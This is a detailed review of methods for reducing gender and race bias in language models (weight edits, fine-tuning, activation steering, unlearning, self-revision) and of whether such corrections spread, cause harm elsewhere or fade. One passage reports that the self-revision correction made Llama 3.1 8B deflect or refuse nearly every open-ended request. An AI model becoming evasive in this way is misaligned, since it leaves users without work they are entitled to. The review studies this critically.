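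Some of the facts are real differences between groups, such as the fact that mothers give birth. Methods that treat the groups as interchangeable tend to damage this knowledge. For example, training BERT on text with swapped gender words left only 75% of its answers unchanged and hardly reduced the stereotype score. FAST did much better on BERT, but Llama 2, the larger model, lost more knowledge than BERT did. The percentages for Llama 2 are consistent with a set of just 28 facts, with the model changing its answer on six of them.

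Chen and colleagues corrected biases taken from six datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The paraphrase score is therefore a better guide to whether the correction works beyond the training sentences.

They also added the stamp to each layer of BERT in turn to test whether the choice of layer mattered. The last layer, which had by far the largest indirect effect, gave the best results. Editing the first few layers barely reduced the bias, while editing the upper-middle layers reduced it but damaged other knowledge.

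### LSDM: an edit at the occupation word

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also restored hidden states to locate bias, but they disrupted the sentence with random noise instead of changing its subject. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, much of the effect came from feed-forward networks in the lower layers, at the last token of the occupation word. Their Least Square Debias Method (LSDM) changes existing weights in these layers.

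It treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns an input vector, or key, into an output vector, or value. The new matrix minimises

‖WE − V*‖² + ‖WP − V₁‖².

E contains the keys for occupation words, and V* contains the values that would make "he" and "she" equally likely without changing the probability of any other word. P contains keys from ordinary text, and V₁ contains the values the original matrix gives for them. The solution comes from a single matrix equation, so the edit itself doesn't require gradually retraining the weights.

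Cai and colleagues edited five models with 6 to 13 billion weights, using 20 sentences for each of 299 occupations. They report an average bias reduction of 71.4%, but the figures in their results table average about 59%. Editing hardly changed the models' general ability. GPT-J's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 69.1% to 68.6%, whereas fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 42.9%.

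However, LSDM is poorly suited to separating tasks. GPT-J and similar models process text from left to right. In "The engineer tested the release because", the model computes the key at "engineer" before it reaches "tested", so the key would be the same if the engineer interviewed customers instead. Since the matrix can return only one value for each key, LSDM uses a compromise value across all the sentences about engineers. An occupation score hides task-level associations through the same kind of averaging. A version of LSDM for tasks would need to take its keys from the words that describe the task.

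### LFTF and the hint test

In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) find one block, meaning one layer with its attention and feed-forward parts, and fine-tune only that block. To find it, they rank the blocks by how much each changes the hidden state when the model reads prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because". The last block ranked highest in the models whose rankings they describe.

This ranking is weak evidence about where the bias is. Qin and colleagues did not compare the prompts with text unrelated to gender, so a block could rank highly just because it changes the hidden state a lot for any text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first block had the second-highest score.

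They measure bias as the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a prompt about an occupation. But a model can get a perfect score by always splitting its probability equally, even in a sentence that says "her". Their second test, GenHintEval, checks for this with 786 prompts that contain "his" or "her". Each prompt scores

F × [P(he) − P(she)],

where F is 1 if the hint is male and −1 if it is female. Suppose the text says "her" and the model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.1. The score is 0.6. A model that ignores the hints averages zero, whether it splits its probability equally or always writes "he".

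| Model and correction | Pronoun gap without hints (lower is better) | Hint score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights fine-tuned | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LFTF | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncorrected | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, LFTF | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Vicuna 7B, uncorrected | 0.42 | 0.74 |
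| Vicuna 7B, LFTF | 0.13 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning all the weights nearly eliminated the gap, but the model stopped using gender information given in the text. A translator with this fault would get the pronoun wrong about half the time, even when the source was clear. Including prompts with hints in the training data might have prevented this. LFTF kept most of the ability to use such information, though the hint score fell for two of the three models.

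Qwen's improvement may be partly an effect of the scoring. LFTF raised the combined probability that Llama 3 8B gave "he" and "she" after a prompt about a nurse from 55% to over 99%. If Qwen changed in the same way, its hint score could rise without any better use of the hints, because its probabilities for gendered pronouns would be larger. It would also have little probability left for "they", which developers would need if they don't want the model to guess gender.

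Qwen's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only one percentage point, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50% to 37%. Qin and colleagues call this a slight decline, although the model solved about a quarter fewer problems.

They also tried four existing fact-editing methods on Llama 3.2 3B, and all four produced a near-total preference for one pronoun. After "The nurse smiled because", the probability of "she" fell from 53% to 0% and that of "he" rose from 2% to 100%. Methods designed to replace one answer with another can easily reverse a stereotype instead of balancing the two answers, as parity requires. When Chen and colleagues tried two of these methods on BERT, the stereotype score hardly changed.

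### BiasEdit: a network that writes the edit

Xu and colleagues train small editor networks to calculate the weight changes. An editor receives a stereotypical sentence, its anti-stereotypical version, and the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the gap between the two sentences' probabilities. It outputs changes for one part of the last few blocks. They train the editor to make the two probabilities equal, and penalise any change in the probability of a meaningless version, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys".

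BiasEdit moved Llama 3 8B's gender stereotype score from 72.3 to 49.2 and Gemma 2B's from 69.3 to 48.6. Its editors receive the test sentences when they calculate each edit, so these scores measure how well they correct those sentences. The edits also weakened Llama 3 considerably. Its preference for meaningful over meaningless text fell from 95.8% to 82.4%, and its accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 70% to 65%. Gemma's preference for meaningful text fell less, from 94.6% to 89.8%, and its BoolQ accuracy barely changed.

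The better layers to edit depend on the method. LSDM worked best in the lower layers, and edits near the top made GPT-J more biased than before. BiasEdit did less damage in the upper blocks. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the bias in the edited layer, since changing a later layer can also offset an association that began earlier.

### How hiring details defeated anti-bias prompts

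Another approach removes the model's internal signal for gender or race instead of a particular association. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this approach on hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés for IT jobs, changing only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

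With these simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was at most about two percentage points in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, and the job's location. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Differences between women and men were usually smaller and favoured women.

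Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the page's language about diversity had caused the bias, but the bias persisted when they deleted those passages.

### Finding and neutralising a direction

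Karvonen and Marks assume that a model represents gender partly as a direction in its activations, the numbers that pass between layers. To find this direction, they run short invented scenarios about men and women through the model and average the activations for each group at each layer. They then subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation and scale the result to length one to get the direction u.

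Let r₊ and r₋ be the two group averages. The neutral point is halfway between them along u:

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).

The correction moves every activation v to this point along u and leaves its other components unchanged:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If men average 3 along this direction and women average −1, b is 1. Activations at 2.5 and −0.5 both move to 1, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish them. The correction applies to every token at every layer while the model runs, and it doesn't change the weights. The same method corrects for race along a separate direction.

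The gap fell below 2.5 points in every realistic prompt tested on the four open models, and usually below 1. The correction also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse.

| Model | Broad knowledge test, before → after | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
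| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this is unlikely to explain all of the increase for Gemma 3 12B. Raising the acceptance rate of half the candidates by 12 points, to match the other half, would raise the average by only 6. The correction seems to have made the model more lenient in general, which matters to an employer with few interview places.

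### Which level this corrects

The direction represents a broad category. The experiment tested it in one narrow use and didn't correct any link between a task and a gender. Karvonen and Marks say they want to keep gender from influencing decisions without necessarily erasing what the model has learned about nurses, for example. Their method corrects for a social category, and a developer can switch it on for a single use.

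This method could suit a model that assigns work. If the model can't infer gender from names, it can't favour women for quality assurance or men for core development, and the developer doesn't have to list the tasks in advance. The method might work less well in translations and stories, where the model has to keep track of a character's gender. Moving "he" and "she" to the same point could make the model ignore gender that the text states, the fault GenHintEval detects. Karvonen and Marks did not test for this fault or have their models divide tasks among people.

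### Would an edit for "testing" reach related tasks?

No published study appears to have tried any of these methods on a list of tasks such as the 56 from software engineering. Voria and colleagues used software engineering tasks, but they had the model perform them, such as classifying requirements, rather than testing which people it associates with them.

FAST scored well on paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote under instructions to keep each bias's meaning and structure, such as "raise the child" for "take care of the child". This suggests that an edit for "tests the program" might also work for "checks the program for faults", but it is little evidence that the edit would work for fixing bugs, which is a different task.

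BiasEdit's results with synonyms are less clear. For gender, the four models started with scores between 45 and 53 on the reworded sentences, so there was little bias to correct. Mistral 7B moved from 48 to 58, further from parity, and two others hardly changed. Llama 3 improved from 45 to 49, but its three scores after editing (for gender, race and religion) are almost identical to those for the original sentences, which may be a copying error.

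FAST would be the easiest method to try on tasks, because its statements can already name any activity. A researcher could edit the model's association between testing and gender, then measure the model on new wordings of testing, on a neighbouring task such as fixing bugs, and on a distant one such as eliciting requirements. The neighbouring task should change only if the researcher had found the same bias there and meant to correct it. The researcher would also need sentences that state the engineer's gender, to check that the edited model still writes "he" for a man who does testing.

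## Whether a narrow correction spreads or causes harm elsewhere

The main objection to task-level correction is that there are far too many tasks, groups and wordings to correct one at a time. How serious this objection is depends on whether a correction for one task carries over to others, and on what else the correction damages.

### A rough count

O*NET's *Task Statements*, the task list of the US occupational database, has 18,838 entries in release 31.0. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, use 90 groups of people, ten in each of nine social categories. With five wordings for each task, the number of combinations is

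18,838 × 90 × 5 = 8,477,100.

Comparing only women and men would still leave 188,380. Neither figure allows for different uses of the same model, which may need different corrections. Checking whether each correction changes any other task would involve about 355 million pairs of tasks. The task list also changes, since O*NET had 18,796 tasks in release 30.1.

These numbers overstate the work in some respects. O*NET links every task to one occupation, so it counts similar work in two occupations twice. It also labels the most relevant and important tasks in each occupation as "core", and a developer could start with those. A software firm that checked the 56 tasks from the translation study, with two genders and five wordings, would need only 560 prompts.

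Measurement is also cheap. Parziale and colleagues paid about one cent per team decision. At that price, one answer for each of the 8.5 million combinations would cost about $85,000, though a reliable estimate would need many answers per combination.

False alarms are harder to avoid. If a researcher tests every task at the usual 5% significance level, a model with no task-level associations would still fail on about 940 of O*NET's tasks and about three of the 56. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but requires more answers per task.

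### Three kinds of spread

The objection would lose much of its force if correcting one task also corrected others. Suppose a developer weakens a model's link between men and testing a program. The correction could spread in three ways:

| Spread to | Example | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the same task | Checking the program for faults | A few tests of edits on reworded sentences |
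| Other tasks | Fixing bugs | Tests on new occupations and new staffing scenarios |
| Other social categories | A link between testing and a nationality | Most studies of spread |

It is nearly always good for a correction to spread to paraphrases of the same task, but it may not be good for it to spread to other tasks. Suppose a model makes 10% of the testers it describes women, and 60% of the engineers who elicit requirements. A correction that multiplies women's odds by nine raises their share of testers to 50%. If it spreads in full to eliciting requirements, women's share there rises to 93%.

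### Paraphrases and other tasks

There is little evidence on paraphrases. Fairness Stamp's corrections carried over to paraphrases written by GPT-4, while BiasEdit's results with synonyms were unclear. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, later tested BiasEdit on StereoSet items in which a new sentence follows the context. It lowered the stereotype score for the category it targeted in 72.5% of runs, but the size of the change varied far more than with the other methods tested.

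They blame the longer text for part of this variation, because BiasEdit had done better in its original tests on single sentences. But they also edited the second-to-last layer of every model instead of choosing the best layers for each, which may have made the results less consistent.

In their work on bias unlearning, Liu and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on text with swapped groups did well on some datasets and categories but generalised poorly to others.

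Direct evidence that a correction spreads from one task to another is hard to find. The closest experiments trained models on many occupations or tasks at once. Shrestha and Srinivasan's corrections carried over to new occupations, and Borah and Mihalcea's carried over to new staffing scenarios.

These results suggest that a developer could train on a varied sample of tasks instead of all 18,838. They don't show that correcting bias in testing alone would also correct it in bug fixing.

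### Unlearning hate speech against women

The best-known favourable result on social categories comes from Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transfer Unlearning*. They collected hate speech against women and had GPT-4 mark the most harmful words in each sentence. They then trained GPT-2 to make those words less likely in that context by raising the loss −log P(word | context), which ordinary training lowers. The training took 50 steps, with eight examples in each.

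The table shows stereotype scores before and after training, where 50 is ideal:

| Category | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.4 → 56.1 | 63.1 → 61.2 |
| Race | 57.8 → 55.0 | 60.0 → 57.4 |
| Religion | 67.6 → 63.8 | 57.0 → 53.2 |

The model lost little of its language ability. Its preference for meaningful over meaningless text fell from 91.2% to 89.9%.

On both tests, the scores for race and religion fell by more than the score for gender, the only category in the training data. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model represents words such as "women" and "Black" in similar ways, because both appear in text about discrimination. Another possibility is that the training made insults less likely, whoever they were about. That would help with hate speech but might not reduce bias in a neutral sentence about who tests the software.

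The changes for religion are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a net change of four sentence pairs out of 105 on CrowS-Pairs and three items out of 79 on StereoSet.

### Training a model to correct stereotypes step by step

Raj and colleagues tried to teach language models a procedure that works for any group. They took five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts a stereotype, and wrote each as three steps. A training example pairs a biased statement with a worked correction. In one, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees because it doubts they can lead. The correction identifies the stereotype, explains why it is unfair, and concludes that leadership depends on skills, experience and merit.

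Llama 3.3 70B wrote the examples. For each training run, the researchers drew 500 of them and added 100 ordinary instructions, so that the model would keep its general abilities.

Researchers tested for spread by training Llama 3.1 8B only on examples about gender and then measuring its bias in other categories. All five techniques reduced bias in the untrained categories on average, by up to 14.8. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a percentage, but its introduction gives it as percentage points. The uncorrected model's CrowS-Pairs score was 65.2, about 15 points from the ideal. Cutting that distance by 14.8% would leave 13 points, while cutting it by 14.8 points would leave less than one. The paper's description of the full results supports the smaller effect.

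The training itself seems to have contributed little. Raj and colleagues trained three models on examples from all nine categories and compared each model's six bias scores before and after. Of the 18 results, two showed a clear improvement, one showed a clear deterioration, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

Most of the gains came from a revision step, in which the model answers, receives the instructions for one of the techniques, and then corrects its own answer. The table shows how much closer Llama 3.1 8B's CrowS-Pairs score came to 50:

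| Correction | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.7 |
| Revision | 11.8 |
| Training and revision | 15.0 |

The revision instructions mention no particular social category, so there is no reason to expect them to help only with gender. They are a promising general correction, but their success isn't evidence that a change to the weights spreads from one category to another.

Revision also doubles the response time, and it can make a model so evasive that it would be useless as a staffing tool, even with a good bias score. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 50 open-ended sentences to complete, and GPT-5.5 rated how far each answer refused or deflected the request, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.10 before training, stayed at 0.10 after training alone, and rose to 1.94 after training and revision.

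### Other recent results on social categories

Some studies of smaller models also found that the benefits of narrow corrections spread to other categories of bias. *Open-DeBias* (2025) describes small added networks trained on five categories, including age and gender. They beat the comparison models on 26 categories outside the training data. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* reports that correcting only gender and racial bias also improved scores for nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance.

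*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports less favourable results. The study corrected Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for gender bias only, then measured bias across nine attributes. Overall scores improved. But in ambiguous contexts, bias became significantly worse for physical appearance in all three models, and results also worsened for sexual orientation and disability.

Raj and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran LFTF as a comparison method, which balances "he" and "she" by fine-tuning one block. Llama 3.1 8B's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions, which cover many categories, rose from 7.4 to 24.4. Two methods that work quite differently produced scores above 22, so part of the increase may come from how the researchers set up the comparison.

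### How often a correction harms another category

Chand and colleagues looked for such harm systematically. They applied four corrections to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion weights, each time targeting one of StereoSet's four categories: gender, profession, race or religion. The corrections were:

- a prompt asking the model to avoid stereotypes about the target category
- removing a direction for that category from the activations at one layer
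- removing the same direction at the last five layers
- BiasEdit

After each correction, they scored all four categories. This gave 160 results for targeted categories and 480 for untargeted ones. Their main score combines bias with language ability:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

LMS is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one, and SS is the stereotype score. A model with perfect language ability and no preference for stereotypes scores 100.

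The score improved significantly in 20.6% of the targeted results and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the untargeted ones. Corrections aimed at profession lowered the profession score by 3.16 points on average, and corrections aimed at race lowered that same score by 3.20. The most natural explanation for such similar losses is general damage to the models rather than a special link between race and profession.

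A model's ICAT score can fall because its language ability falls, even if its bias doesn't change. If the stereotype score stays at 60 while language ability falls from 90 to 80, ICAT drops from 72 to 64. Chand and colleagues also plotted stereotype scores separately and found many cases where bias fell in the targeted category but rose in others.

Some results were much worse than the averages. One BiasEdit run produced one of the three largest reductions in stereotypes for an untargeted category, but cut language ability by more than 20%. Averaged over all corrections, Qwen2.5 3B became more stereotypical and less coherent.

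However, most of these corrections also failed to lower the stereotype score in the category they targeted. The prompt lowered it in 45% of runs, and removing a direction did so in 35% or 42.5%, depending on the number of layers. Random changes would lower it about half the time. These results are a good reason to avoid these versions of the methods, but they are weak evidence about the side effects of a correction that works.

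### How much StereoSet can show

The number of test items limits what the results can show about each category. Chand and colleagues used 976 items about race, 827 about profession, 242 about gender and only 78 about religion, so a single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points. Religion had both the largest beneficial spillovers and the largest harmful ones, as one would expect from a small sample. The researchers acknowledge that the sample size may explain this result, but they also suggest that models associate religion closely with other categories.

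Some items are also poor measures of bias. In one, the context is "My neighbor is Hispanic." The stereotypical continuation is that he doesn't speak English, and the anti-stereotypical one is that he went to college and is a teacher. The two continuations differ in topic and length, so a model could prefer one for reasons unrelated to ethnicity.

StereoSet also has no category for tasks. Its profession items concern stereotypes about people in a job, such as what a typical engineer is like, not which engineer is assigned testing work. The study justifies checking other categories after a correction, but it doesn't show how often correcting a single task would cause harm.

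### Corrections in other languages

A correction may also have to work in languages that its training examples didn't include. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned four chat models on English text and tested them in other languages, including Dutch, Turkish and Korean. Training on 95,000 sentences that counter stereotypes reduced bias in nearly all cases. But the models became worse at answering questions, wrote less varied text, and replied in the wrong language more often.

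With Llama 3.1 8B, the correction spread to more social categories in other languages than in English. Most types of bias fell on translated BBQ questions, but only age and gender bias, both of which the training data covered, fell on the English questions.

The correction may really have spread, but the loss of ability could also explain this result. A model that picks answers at random has a BBQ bias score of about zero, so a model that understands Dutch less well after training may look fairer in Dutch.

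Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend correcting a model in the language people will use it in, especially if its training data contained little of that language. This makes language another factor to consider in task-level correction.

### Why general corrections can fade

Developers could avoid the counting problem by correcting a model once, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. But later fine-tuning could bring the bias back.

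In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) debiased BERT, a small masked language model, using text in which they had balanced male and female words. The model then had a StereoSet score of 53.2, where 50 is ideal. After they fine-tuned it for three tasks, the score rose to between 54.5 and 54.9, roughly 50% further from the ideal.

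One use was predicting a person's occupation from a biography. The bias score was 0.018 in a model that had never been corrected and 0.013 in the corrected one, so some of the correction's benefit remained. But the corrected model's accuracy was 67%, compared with 72% for the uncorrected model.

The researchers attribute the fading to forgetting. Fine-tuning changes attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, and can undo their correction. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing the heads that the correction had improved. This lowered the bias score for predicting occupations to 0.003, with 66% accuracy.

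They doubt that the same problem affects large models that people use through instructions, because nobody fine-tunes those models further. It could still affect a firm that fine-tunes an open model on its own staffing records. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) also report in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias, but their work again concerns BERT models.

General corrections in the prompt can also have uneven effects. Sivakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 8B review its own answers to BBQ questions, then measured how closely its bias after the review matched its underlying bias. The link weakened for nationality and physical appearance, strengthened for sexual orientation, and did not change for age, religion or socioeconomic status.

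### Combining a general correction with task checks

A developer could train a general correction on varied tasks and groups, and leave each firm to check the few tasks it uses the model for. To check a staffing tool, a firm would send the same requests with the names swapped and count who gets each task. With about 400 requests for each arrangement of names, this test would detect a gap of 10 percentage points four times out of five. At one cent per request, the 800 requests would cost about $8.

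The general correction can reduce bias in tasks that nobody has listed, while checks on specific tasks can find biased associations that the correction missed or created, or that returned after later fine-tuning. The checks also measure the decisions that affect people, which matters because a model's bias in one realistic use is a poor guide to its bias in another.

A general correction can reduce a model's abilities without reducing its bias. It may also push in the wrong direction for a particular use, as steering more testing to women would have done in the student teams. For staffing decisions, removing names and pronouns may be better, since, like a general correction, it doesn't require a list of tasks.

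A firm's checks find only the biases it tests for. A comparison of women's and men's names would not have revealed that GPT-5.2 favoured students with Nigerian names for quality assurance. The firm must also repeat the checks whenever the model or the prompt changes, and a small firm may have nobody to do this.

The combination suits staffing better than translation or open-ended chat. A staffing tool has a limited set of tasks and a manager who can review the decisions. Chatbot users bring tasks that nobody anticipated, and each sees only a few of the answers, so only the developer or an outside researcher with a large sample could detect the pattern.
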